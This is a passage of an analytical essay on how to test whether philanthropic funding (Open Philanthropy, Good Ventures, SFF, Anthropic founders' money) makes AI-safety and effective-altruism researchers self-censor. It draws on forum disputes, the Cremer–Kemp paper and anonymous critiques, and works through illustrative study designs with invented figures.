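Germany's Bundesbank is a useful comparison because its leaders publicly criticised QE. On average, its economists estimated a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points smaller than academics did, while economists at other euro-area central banks estimated a larger effect than academics did. If other central banks' estimates were higher only because people who believe in intervention join central banks, the Bundesbank's economists should have estimated larger effects too. But only two Bundesbank papers covered output, and sceptics of QE may prefer to work for a sceptical bank.

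Fabo and colleagues also tested whether economists were especially favourable to their own bank's programme, as they might be if they feared their employer. They found no support for this, but the test was weak because few of the papers covered more than one country. They concluded that their evidence was consistent with influence by managers but did not establish causation. Differences in prior beliefs could explain much of the gap, and they had no direct evidence about the economists' prior beliefs.

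### Charities before and after a donation

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) came closer to following the same people through the start of a grant. American federal agencies must invite public comments on the rules they propose. The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with donations from large companies' foundations, and found 11,531 charities and other nonprofits that had received a grant and commented on at least one rule.

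A drug company and a health charity often comment on the same rules because they work in the same field. To allow for this, the researchers compared each pair of company and charity with itself over time. The chance that both commented on the same rule was 76 per cent higher when the company had donated to the charity that year or the year before. The increase was 46 per cent in a stricter analysis that allowed for years in which a company or charity was unusually active. In that analysis, donations made just after the comments showed no such link, so companies don't appear to have been rewarding charities for comments they had already made.

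After a donation, the wording of a charity's comments was also closer to the company's than usual for that pair, by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation. The shift was small, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. A separate measure of how negative the comments were showed no increase in agreement.

Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million, with no conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear". This looks more like pressure than a funder choosing recipients who already agreed with it, because the association changed its position. But the dentists could have changed their minds after rereading the research.

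Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the general pattern. Under "comments-for-sale", charities change what they say in return for money. Under "comments facilitation", a company notices that a charity already agrees with it about a coming rule and pays the charity to comment. Comparing each company-charity pair with itself over time rules out a permanent similarity between the two as the explanation, but the company could still be timing its grants to rules on which they already agree. The researchers point out that this would require very precise targeting.

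The charities also spoke more after receiving money. Similarly, a new grantee in AI safety may publish more posts that agree with her funder because she can now afford to write. To detect chilling, a study using this method would have to check whether she has stopped making her earlier objections, as well as count what she has added.

### What surveys of AI researchers can show

The best-known surveys of AI researchers were designed to measure expectations about AI and are poorly suited to comparing people by funder. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely a very bad outcome was, and 44 replied. Respondents could state their affiliation, so a reader could match some answers to employers and then to published grants.

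The groups would be too small to show much. Suppose half of the 44 depended on Open Philanthropy, and 40 per cent of them held a view that 60 per cent of the others held. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 29 points either way. The answers also date from before the public argument over pausing AI, and they concern the size of the risk, a subject on which Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy funded many people who disagreed with it.

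Severin Field's larger 2025 survey of 111 AI experts divides them into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and compares their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. The results can't be split by funder. But the least worried experts tended to know least about the safety arguments, so a raw gap between safety grantees and other researchers could also reflect what each group has read.

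AI Impacts, a research group, published its latest survey in September 2026. It drew the samples for its earlier surveys from people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. This is a good way to learn what the wider field thinks, but most of these people have never applied to Coefficient Giving or SFF, so comparing university researchers with company researchers would show nothing about either funder.

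Outsiders can't look up the grants of anonymous survey respondents, so respondents would have to report what share of their income comes from each funder and when the first grant began. Estimating the gap between funded and unfunded researchers to within 10 percentage points would require roughly 190 people in each group. The survey would also need questions about the funder's own decisions.

Researchers without funding are hard to find. University researchers may not depend on philanthropists, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces a finding that the large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. An academic who opposes a pause may therefore have a financial reason to do so.

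Job titles can hide such ties. Casper and colleagues report that a 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. A survey relying on listed employers would have counted those five only as academics.

### Grantees of two different funders

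Comparing the grantees of two funders with different views avoids having to find unfunded researchers. Open Philanthropy and SFF suit this comparison. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A LessWrong commenter singled out SFF's grants for supporting groups that work with a worried public to restrict dangerous AI development. The commenter complained that people in Open Philanthropy's network preferred to work with AI companies and national-security interests.

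Another commenter claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's leadership on AI had steered many people towards testing models and towards *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company promises stronger safety measures as its models become more capable. The commenter blamed a bias towards trusting companies, but also thought the funder's staff probably had different expectations about how AI would develop. If so, the staff's preference was sincere, and grantees who shared it may have been too.

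These are critics' impressions of the two funders. Muehlhauser describes grantees who advocated nearly opposite policies, which suggests that the views of those Open Philanthropy funded were far from uniform. A proper comparison would take everyone either funder supported in a given year and classify what they had said publicly about whether AI development should pause and whether companies' own safety policies are an adequate safeguard.

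Suppose a survey found that 20 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grantees and 60 per cent of SFF's favoured a pause (the numbers here are invented). Each group would resemble its funder, so the evidence about AI can't have brought everyone to the same conclusion. But the survey wouldn't show whether the grantees held these opinions before they were funded. If 25 and 57 per cent had favoured a pause before either funder paid them, the gap would already have been 32 points, and selection would explain most of the current 40. The other 8 points could come from fear of displeasing the funder, or from what the grantees learned from their new colleagues.

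If SFF's grantees agreed with Tallinn as closely as Open Philanthropy's grantees agreed with their funder, that agreement would not be evidence that Open Philanthropy was unusually intolerant of dissent. Critics would have to show that its grantees changed their views more after being funded than SFF's did, or that they were less willing to criticise their funder.

Grantees of both funders would be especially useful to study. If they are afraid of offending either funder, many of them would probably avoid discussing a pause. If both funders simply chose people they liked, these grantees may hold moderate views, but they would probably state them as openly as anyone else. FAR.AI, whose backers include both funders, is one place to look.

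Habryka wrote in 2024 that he had the impression FAR.AI had been unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it towards training newcomers and away from research it considered important. He added that FAR.AI depended less on Open Philanthropy than others did. If he was right, having several funders may make it easier to resist one of them. But he was not speaking for FAR.AI, and he was describing pressure on its choice of work. A funder can apply that kind of pressure without discouraging anyone from criticising the funder.

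The best records for this comparison come from before 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF's main round. Even before that, SFF relied on several recommenders with differing priorities, so it was harder for a researcher to guess what would please SFF.

### ARC and METR as unfunded comparators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and METR look like a more direct comparison. By Habryka's account, both mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money. They did so because of conflicts of interest, not their opinions, so funder selection should be less of a problem than usual. Habryka guessed that both could have had funding if they had wanted it.

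However, they were not fully separate from the funder. Habryka said in the same thread that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly, and he treated ARC as a case where the conflict had turned out to be possible to overcome. Another participant looked through Open Philanthropy's technical grants and named METR among the main recipients. Anyone using the two organisations as a comparison group would have to establish what each received and when.

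The conflicts of interest also complicate the comparison with grantees. Habryka attributed ARC's conflict to the connection between its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. People with close ties to a funder's staff may share their outlook or be reluctant to embarrass them, with or without a grant. If ARC's researchers criticised Open Philanthropy as rarely as its grantees did, friendship could be the reason. More frequent criticism would be more informative, because the personal ties should have discouraged it.

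METR could be careful about criticising AI companies for reasons other than funding, because it needs their cooperation to test models before release. It also helped to develop responsible scaling policies in 2023, when it was still part of ARC. If it was not taking Open Philanthropy's money at the time, then people can come to favour company-led safety policies without being paid by that funder, though they might still have picked up the idea from friends who were paid by it.

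Cotra's move to METR may have removed the conflict at ARC that Habryka described. If ARC now accepts a grant from Coefficient Giving, a reader could compare its researchers' later statements with their earlier ones to see whether they become more guarded. The comparison would be only weak evidence, because ARC is a small group that works mainly on theory and may say too little about funders or policy to show a change.

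## Whether silence follows the funder's sensitivities or the difficulty of the topic

A researcher writes about many subjects, and only some of them could annoy her funder. If she argues freely about research methods but never mentions the foundation's grants, general shyness can't be the reason for her silence. But grants may simply be harder to write about, since outsiders rarely know why a funder made them.

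These invented figures illustrate how to tell the two explanations apart. They show how many posts a group of funded authors and a group of unfunded authors each write in a year.

| Topic | Funded authors | Unfunded authors |
|---|---|---|
| Funder-sensitive, easy | 4 | 10 |
| Funder-sensitive, hard | 2 | 5 |
| Other, easy | 12 | 12 |
| Other, hard | 6 | 6 |

Difficulty halves everyone's output. Sensitivity affects the two groups differently. On easy topics, funded authors write a third as much about sensitive subjects as about others (4 against 12), while unfunded authors write five sixths as much (10 against 12). Dividing one by the other gives

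(4/12) ÷ (10/12) = 0.4.

The result is the same for the hard topics, so sensitivity cuts the funded authors' output to 40 per cent of what it would be if they reacted as unfunded authors do. Difficulty can't explain this, because it reduces both groups' output by the same proportion. A difference in free time can't explain it either. If grants let the funded authors write twice as much about everything, they would write 8 posts against 24, and the ratio would still be a third.

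A reader who doesn't separate topics by difficulty could easily infer fear where there is none. For example, the unfunded authors have no grant to lose, yet they wrote 5 posts on hard topics that are sensitive for the funder and 12 on easy topics that are not.

The table also has too few posts for its figures to be trusted. If its 57 posts were all the data, the uncertainty range around the 0.4 would be about 0.13 to 1.26, which includes 1, meaning no effect. With ten times as many posts, the range would be about 0.28 to 0.58.

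Even a precise estimate of 0.4 would not rule out genuine agreement, because funded authors may object less to what their funder does. One way around this is to find a topic on which the funder's attitude changed. Researchers have no particular reason to change their own opinions in the same month, so a sudden change in how much grantees say about the topic would be better evidence of caution.

### Classing the topics before counting

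To test whether grantees avoid topics that are sensitive for their funder, a researcher has to identify those topics from evidence other than grantees' silence, such as what the funder said at the time. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' exits, Moskovitz described his anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work". He also didn't want to wake up to find somebody he loathed "getting platformed" and discover that he had paid for the platform. A researcher could use these remarks to class American party politics and the choice of speakers at grantees' events as sensitive.

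Raters who haven't seen the counts need to judge how difficult each topic is. They could consider how much technical knowledge a post requires and how much of the necessary information is public. For example, someone criticizing a published grant can start from the funder's grants database, but someone criticizing a refusal needs correspondence that only the applicant and the funder have. Some topics will also be easier for grantees than for outsiders, or the reverse. A grantee usually knows more than an outsider about how her funder works, so if she writes less about it, the ratio understates the evidence for reluctance, unless she learned what she knows in confidence.

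The raters should also date each judgement, because a topic's sensitivity can change. If two raters can't agree on a topic, it is safest to leave it out before the counting starts.

### What Good Ventures left and reopened

Good Ventures changed what it would fund twice in sixteen months. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Good Ventures* dates the announcement of the foundation's exits from some areas of funding to 14 June 2024. The foundation's statement, which Berger shared that day, said the exits made up less than 10 per cent of any one focus area and closed no whole programme. It attributed the decision to Good Ventures rather than to Open Philanthropy's staff.

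The statement did not name the areas. Moskovitz was reluctant to give more detail when asked, and later explained that he wanted to avoid attacks from effective altruists, who "want to debate the borders". The list below therefore comes from several people, some better placed to know than others. Open Philanthropy reopened part of the list in an update on 1 October 2025.

| Area | Position in 2024 | Who said so | October 2025 update |
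|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) | Would not fund | Berger | Open |
| Invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp and insects | Left | A commenter; staff at an affected organisation | Not mentioned |
| Wild animal welfare | Left | The same two sources | Not mentioned |
| Gene editing | Left | One commenter, unsure of the scope | Not mentioned |
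| Parts of the rationality community around LessWrong | Left | Habryka | Not mentioned |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Would not fund | Muehlhauser | A wider range, case by case |
| Macrostrategy and futurism (research on humanity's long-run prospects) | Apparently restricted | Implied by the later update | Case by case |

Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so it was not strictly an exit. The October update also played down its own importance, because Open Philanthropy could by then send many such projects to other donors.

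If grantees avoid subjects their funder dislikes, those with Good Ventures money should have said less about digital minds after June 2024, compared with unfunded researchers, and more after October 2025. They should also have said less about invertebrates, but with no recovery after October 2025, since the update didn't mention them. Comparing a subject that reopened with one that apparently didn't helps rule out a general revival of interest in the forum, which would raise both.

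Discussion of digital minds did not stop. In the comments on the announcement, people argued at length about whether AI systems would suffer in the near future and whether anyone should offer them deals in return for revealing that they were misaligned. One commenter mentioned that the forum would soon hold a debate week on the subject. A debate week would increase the number of posts just after Good Ventures ruled out funding, however nervous some grantees were. A total for the whole forum would therefore show very little, and a useful count would have to record who was paying each author.

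It would also have to separate people who became reluctant to speak from people who lost the means to do the work. A grantee who tests AI models for a living and used to comment on AI welfare in her spare time doesn't need a grant to keep commenting. Suppose a group of grantees and a group of unfunded researchers, none of them specialists in digital minds, each wrote 30 comments on the subject in the six months before the announcement. In the next six months, the grantees wrote 15 and the unfunded researchers wrote 27. The drop among unfunded researchers suggests that interest fell by a tenth. That decline alone would predict 27 comments from the grantees too, but they wrote only 56 per cent of that number. Lost salaries can't explain the gap, because nobody in either group was paid to work on digital minds.

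The timing of any recovery after a funder returns to a field would also help. Papers would recover slowly, because someone has to write a proposal, hire staff and do the research, but a person who had been keeping quiet could comment the same day. The reopening was itself news, so the count should exclude posts about it.

Insect welfare research comes closer to showing whether researchers go quiet because they lack money or because they are reluctant to speak. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous eighteen months and was now ending its funding for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain the insect research through 2026, so the researchers could continue without Good Ventures. If they published as much as before but stopped arguing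 publicly that insects matter, lack of money would be a poor explanation.

The Rethink Priorities staff member would have had a reason for caution if the organisation still wanted Good Ventures' money for other projects. Habryka believed that a group associated with an area the funder had dropped could lose its remaining grants, and he called the policy a "blacklist". Moskovitz accepted that he had needed "broad strokes", since he couldn't know every grantee. The staff member nevertheless named the funder and described the damage openly. This suggests that any fear was not overwhelming, although someone appealing for donations has to explain why the money ran out.

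### Right-of-centre policy work

Grantees who misjudge what a funder dislikes may avoid more than they need to. In 2024, Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. He thought this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party, and argued that funded policy groups would avoid people on the right for fear of losing all their funding.

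Muehlhauser conceded only that Good Ventures avoided some right-of-centre advocacy. He added that the boundaries might shift, and they did in October 2025. He also distinguished such advocacy from contact with Republicans, which Good Ventures was paying for directly, and gave the example of the fellows of Horizon, an organisation that places technology specialists in government.

Habryka thanked Muehlhauser for the clarification but thought the original post had done harm, because most readers would have inferred from it that Good Ventures had no such preference. They also disagreed about how far other donors could fill the gap. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95 per cent or more. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that the share was more than 90 per cent across all causes, but allowed that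 it might be substantially lower in AI governance, which is the share that matters to an AI policy group choosing its audience.

Another forum discussion around that time shows how hard it is to classify topics once an argument has started. Somebody repeated Habryka's claim, and the leader of an organisation replied only, "This is false." Habryka objected that nobody could do much with a flat denial from a senior person. Others looked for counterexamples and found that Open Philanthropy had supported Civita, a right-of-centre think tank in Norway, which Habryka thought irrelevant to American politics. They also found three immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian origins, and a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a centre at the American Conservative Union. The 2021 grant is a clear counterexample to the idea that Open Philanthropy had *never* funded the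 American right, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about 2024, because Habryka dated Moskovitz's growing concern about his reputation to mid-2023 at the earliest.

One participant then gave a language model the list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that there was no public counterexample in it. He admitted that few would be expected anyway, less than a year after the policy change. A second participant asked for the same search in the other direction. The model seemed to count animal advocacy, global health and pro-housing groups as left-wing, though pro-housing groups have supporters in both parties.

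The absence of right-wing grants means little without a count of left-wing grants that uses the same standard. If only two grants on the list were clearly partisan and the funder had no preference, there would be a 25 per cent chance that both leaned left. With ten, the chance that all leaned left would be about 0.1 per cent.

A grants list shows what the funder chose, not whether grantees censored themselves. Testing for self-censorship would require counting what grantees wrote for conservative readers or said at conservative events. Any increase after October 2025 could reflect the election eleven months earlier, when Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures' grantees to deal with Republicans more for that reason alone. The election gave American policy groups without Good Ventures money the same incentive, so the count would need to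 include them for comparison.

### Which targets grantees criticise

Habryka also thought some organisations were riskier to criticise than others. He considered OpenAI a safe target because Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left to protect there. Their relationship had broken down after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then had to take him back. Habryka called criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". Mixing praise with criticism would be fine, but telling the company that it was harming the world and should stop might count as bad judgement. He thought Open Philanthropy had been much more sensitive about this in the past. He later described Good Ventures and Moskovitz as the riskiest targets.

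If he was right, grantees should criticise OpenAI freely, Anthropic more carefully and Good Ventures hardly at all. Muehlhauser's thread seems to offer a test. To show that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees did criticise AI companies, Muehlhauser posted 32 links that a colleague had gathered. He called them a "convenience sample", meaning examples that were easy to find.

A reader questioned some of the names on the list, including Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again. His colleague checked the list again and found that two of the writers wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser offered a similar post by a grantee, Matt Reardon. Without the two journalists' posts, the original list has 30 items.

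| Target identified by the link | Items |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | 1 |
| Several AI companies | 2 |
| No company identified (posts on X) | 27 |
| Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures | 0 |

The Anthropic item is an article about the company's research on interpreting its models. The two broader ones are a safety index that graded several companies, with grantees among the graders, and an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns. Muehlhauser didn't label the posts on X by company, but they can be dated because each post's number encodes when it was written. Thirteen of the 27 appeared between 17 May and 6 June 2024, around when OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became public. Eight more appeared between 25 September and 1 October, a week that began with the resignation of OpenAI's chief technology officer and reports that the company would restructure as a for-profit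 business. Much of the list is therefore probably about OpenAI, which Habryka considered a safe target.

This fits his ranking, but OpenAI also gave people more to criticise in those weeks than Anthropic did. The comparison with unfunded authors would account for that difference. Suppose that in a year grantees criticised OpenAI 40 times and Anthropic 5 times, while unfunded authors criticised OpenAI 40 times and Anthropic 10 times. Both groups would have criticised OpenAI more, but grantees would have criticised Anthropic half as often for the same amount of criticism of OpenAI. The study should also record how severe each criticism was, since Habryka expected grantees to object to particular decisions by Anthropic but not to say that it shouldn't exist.

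Muehlhauser's list can't provide these figures, because his colleague was looking for criticism and had no reason to record its absence. It does show that some people with Open Philanthropy money criticised AI companies under their own names. But if 500 people had such money and each had a 5 per cent chance of criticising a company in a given year, about 25 would do so, which is more than the 16 accounts behind the list's 27 posts. Adam Gleave wrote six of the posts, and FAR.AI, which he runs, has several other funders. We can't infer anything from the list's lack of criticism of Good Ventures, because nobody was looking for criticism of the foundation.

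Muehlhauser had also written that AI companies' precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised the companies "too infrequently". A grantee who took him at his word would conclude that his team welcomed such criticism. The list is therefore better evidence of grantees' freedom to criticise AI companies than of their freedom to discuss topics that might embarrass the funder.

### An invitation to criticise the funder

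The forum thread that invited complaints about Open Philanthropy removes one ordinary reason for silence, because people who think unprompted criticism is rude may be willing to answer when asked. The writer's opening example was that most of the money for technical AI safety research seemed to go to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary to get funding. The writer thought the funder should let a larger and more varied group of people award some of its money, and publish how much went to organisations whose leaders had been in intimate relationships with its grantmakers.

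One reply shows why the analysis has to consider the difficulty of the topic. The commenter pointed out that the post could seem to list every major recipient, and supplied public figures for 2021 and 2022. The commenter agreed that conflicts of interest were a problem but traced them to the field's social life. People moved to Berkeley to be near others in the field, went to the same parties and often had no social life outside it, so grantmakers and grantees inevitably dated. Having more people award the money might not help if the funder chose them from the same circle.

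This is fairly pointed criticism of how Open Philanthropy worked, but the post explicitly avoided blaming any individual. Only a well-informed insider could name a grant that went to the wrong organisation for personal reasons, and she might depend on the people she named. We can't tell from the thread whether such cases are missing because people didn't know of them or because they were afraid to name them. It would help to compare the thread with a similar invitation to criticise an organisation that gives no grants but whose members have equally close personal ties. If insiders named bad decisions there but discussed only general structures at Open Philanthropy, ignorance would be a less convincing explanation.

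### Money from Anthropic

A more ambitious test could begin before most of the evidence exists. According to a forum essay that drew on reporting by Transformer, Anthropic was worth $380 billion in early 2026 and its co-founders had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity. A $6 billion share sale and a planned stock-market listing would turn some of that wealth into cash. Much of the donated money would go to AI safety, including to groups whose job is to examine or restrain companies like Anthropic.

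The essay expressed a worry that these groups would lose the ability to reach conclusions that threatened their donors' interests, even if everyone involved was sincere. To make this testable, it predicted that within five years Anthropic wealth would supply more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that had recommended binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the rest. It accepted that it would be wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

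These predictions are mainly about whom funders choose to support. Finding out whether the money also makes people quieter requires following groups that receive it.

The study could compare each group's public criticism of Anthropic with its criticism of OpenAI, before and after it first receives a donation from Anthropic's founders or staff. In this invented example, both sets of groups have the same baseline.

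| | Criticism of Anthropic, before → after | Criticism of OpenAI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that take the money | 10 → 8 | 20 → 32 |
| Groups that do not | 10 → 15 | 20 → 30 |

Groups without the funder's money criticised Anthropic half as often as OpenAI in both periods. Recipients criticised Anthropic half as often as OpenAI in the first period and a quarter as often in the second. Their criticism of Anthropic fell by only two statements, but they became more critical of OpenAI while other groups became more critical of both companies. If OpenAI had merely had a worse year than Anthropic, the ratio for the other groups, in the second row, would have fallen too.

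Donors will prefer groups that already like Anthropic. Comparing each group with its own past accounts for this, provided the comparison starts before the group hoped for a donation. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its responsible scaling policy is a useful test, because it drew criticism for dropping what many people had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks became too great. Groups that objected to similar changes at other companies but said nothing about this one may already have been holding back.

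The comparison groups can have ties to Anthropic, as long as those ties stay about the same throughout. Groups with no ties would be difficult to find, because both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic early. Groups that rely on government money or grants from older foundations would be even better, and the essay mentions the Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations as possible sources.

Silence about the donations themselves is also worth measuring. A commenter under the essay claimed that similar posts appeared about once a month, usually received 20 to 50 votes, and almost never drew a reply from anyone powerful in the movement. Busy people ignore most posts, so researchers would need to check how often the same people reply to equally popular posts on other subjects.

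Hidden donations could make the main test understate the effect of the money. Anthropic staff can give anonymously or through an intermediary, and a group may not know that a donor's money came from Anthropic shares. Suppose the money halves a group's relative criticism of Anthropic, but three in ten of the comparison groups have also received some without anyone recording it. The comparison groups' average would then fall to 85 per cent of its old level, and the known recipients' criticism would appear to have fallen to 59 per cent of normal instead of 50. Groups could prevent much of this error by publishing the date of each large gift and whether the donor holds Anthropic shares.

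## Whether people say different things in private or anonymously

A grantee who never posts about her funder may still complain about it to friends. If she does, genuine agreement can't explain her public silence.

The Hindu quotes the social scientist Timur Kuran describing *preference falsification* as "misrepresenting one's genuine wants under perceived social pressures". A passage from his 1995 book, reproduced in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express without social pressure, from the public preference she actually conveys. Ines, the invented grantee, would be falsifying her preference if she praised her funder's strategy while her critical draft sat on her laptop. Saying nothing would be milder, but her colleagues may still conclude that she approves.

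Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including those who took part. *Now out of Never* argues that people hid their dislike of their governments and so misled one another about how secure those governments were. Opposition could grow very quickly if enough people lost their fear.

Whether private disagreement becomes public can depend on a small difference in one person's caution. Suppose ten researchers privately think a funder has made a mistake. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten eventually speak. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, only the first speaks, even though all ten hold the same opinions as before.

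Kuran wrote about people who adjust what they say to what they think most others want, but a grantee can fear a single foundation even when all her colleagues agree with her. If those colleagues spoke up, it would help her mainly by making it awkward for the foundation to stop funding so many critics at once.

When people say different things in private than in public, that alone doesn't show why, because politeness or a dislike of public argument can cause the difference as easily as fear of losing a grant. One forum user knew many people who avoided posting important things there because upset readers might respond and downvotes can be frightening. Even a professor with a permanent salary could avoid posting for those reasons.

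Some people have said in private that they fear funders. In *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, RobertM (2023) wrote that he had kept hearing this since moving to Berkeley about six months earlier to work on LessWrong. Some of the reluctance to speak that he heard about concerned unpleasant encounters between individuals, but most of it was fear of things like annoying an important funder by criticising ideas it supported or questioning its honesty. The stories surprised him every time, so he probably wasn't collecting them to confirm a suspicion. But he was relying on personal experience, and LessWrong belongs to Habryka's nonprofit, where worries about funders may come up more than elsewhere.

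### The paper by Cremer and Kemp

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper on how researchers study existential risks, the threats, including AI, that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They thought the field lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the most influential. They thought it mixed particular moral values into what looked like a neutral analysis of risk.

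Cremer described the making of the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk*. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to be sceptical, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments, but others accused the authors of bad intentions. She called it the most emotionally draining paper the two had written, and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

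Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that their criticism was invalid because the field was already diverse and welcomed dissent. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who favoured the approach being criticised. These people, many of them senior scholars, said in private that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from its funders, such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they didn't know whether these concerns were warranted.

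Other readers thanked the authors privately for "standing in the firing line". Some had reached the same conclusions independently but asked the authors not to link their names to them. These readers are the clearest case of a gap between private and public views, since they disagreed and took care to keep it private. Cremer didn't say how many there were or what each of them feared. They didn't speak publicly even after one signed critique had appeared, though they might have if they had only been waiting for someone else to go first.

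She also described pressures other than money. She wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. In the discussion that followed, she added that only members of the movement who were upset by the paper had complained about its rigour, and that their complaints seemed to her to be about membership and friendship. One commenter attributed the hostility mainly to the paper itself, which the commenter said took on too much at once and often asserted its case without arguing for it.

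### Fear of retaliation and retaliation itself

The funders who replied were friendly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was pained that people had discouraged the authors. He said he was excited to fund in-depth critical work on the movement's ideas or on the practical conclusions people had drawn from them. He invited anyone who wanted money for such work to write to him, and said he would try to consider their suggestions, or pass them to others, by the end of January.

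Another grantmaker promised not to hold criticism of this kind against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. The writer of a third reply said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and asked whether somebody could make sure those people saw the comment. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, was also interested in paying for critiques.

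These replies are limited evidence of how funders behave, because a funder who intended to punish critics would be unlikely to say so. But they did make retaliation riskier, because a suspicious refusal the following year would have looked bad after a public promise.

Aaron Gertler also thought the senior scholars were wrong. He disclosed that he was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. He had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he heard many private conversations among leaders and funders. He had looked hard for proof that funders punished critics and had found none. He noted that the Future of Humanity Institute had kept its funding, and that the other author's institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wasn't in Open Philanthropy's grants database. Open Philanthropy therefore had no grant to the centre that it could cut, but it could still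 refuse to make a first one, which gives a centre hoping for a grant a reason to be careful.

Cremer largely agreed with him about the funder. She and Kemp had asked the scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to react badly, and found the answers unconvincing. Her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. She worried that people with influence over junior researchers' money and jobs expected it to retaliate and acted on that expectation.

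So her account is good evidence that some senior people expected funders to retaliate, but almost no evidence that funders did. That distinction may be little comfort to a junior researcher. Suppose the director of a small institute thinks a critical paper has a one-in-ten chance of costing the institute its main grant. He asks the researcher to drop the paper and lets her see that her contract depends on it. She is then right to fear for her contract even if he is wrong about the funder, and the funder's assurance will help her only if it convinces him.

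Outsiders can't check the account because Cremer and Kemp chose to protect the reviewers' privacy. In 2023, a reader who disputed many of the claims made by the movement's critics said he had seen no evidence that the two were received as they described. The reviewers' messages could settle this, if they still exist.

The discussion under Cremer's post may also have left nervous readers unsure what a funder would tolerate. One commenter argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. The commenter was not speaking for a funder, and said this paper didn't justify cutting anyone's funding. Several people objected that the right response to a bad idea is a counterargument. But a researcher with an unorthodox paper can't know whether a grantmaker will consider it wrong and harmful or only unorthodox.

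### Critics who hid their names

Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously but decided against it. *Doing EA Better*, a long critique by about ten people, was published anonymously in January 2023. Its contributors thought open critics could lose funding and access to effective altruism events, among other things, and in their experience funding had mattered most. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

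Prominent funders had said that applicants could be frank, and the contributors were sure they meant it. But the grantmakers seemed to them to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and people had seen some grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors were not "value-aligned". The contributors took this to mean loyal to a whole package of beliefs. They also thought the funders were so closely connected that if an applicant admitted heretical views to one, the others would hear of it. If that is right, having several funders to apply to protects a critic much less than it appears to.

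The contributors also thought effective altruism was very open to shallow criticism, such as a technical correction in the movement's own vocabulary, but resistant to deep criticism, meaning attacks on prominent people or basic assumptions.

Anonymous critics elsewhere gave vaguer reasons for withholding their names. In 2023 somebody asked on the forum why Open Philanthropy had given a $500,000 biosecurity grant to an organisation called Helena, which appeared to have no record in that field. The writer had once applied unsuccessfully for a job at Open Philanthropy, and worked for an organisation it had funded in the past. They stayed semi-anonymous partly for convenience and partly because they would keep working in the same field as the funder. That suggests some wariness of Open Philanthropy, but probably not strong fear, since the writer added that readers could easily work out who they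 were.

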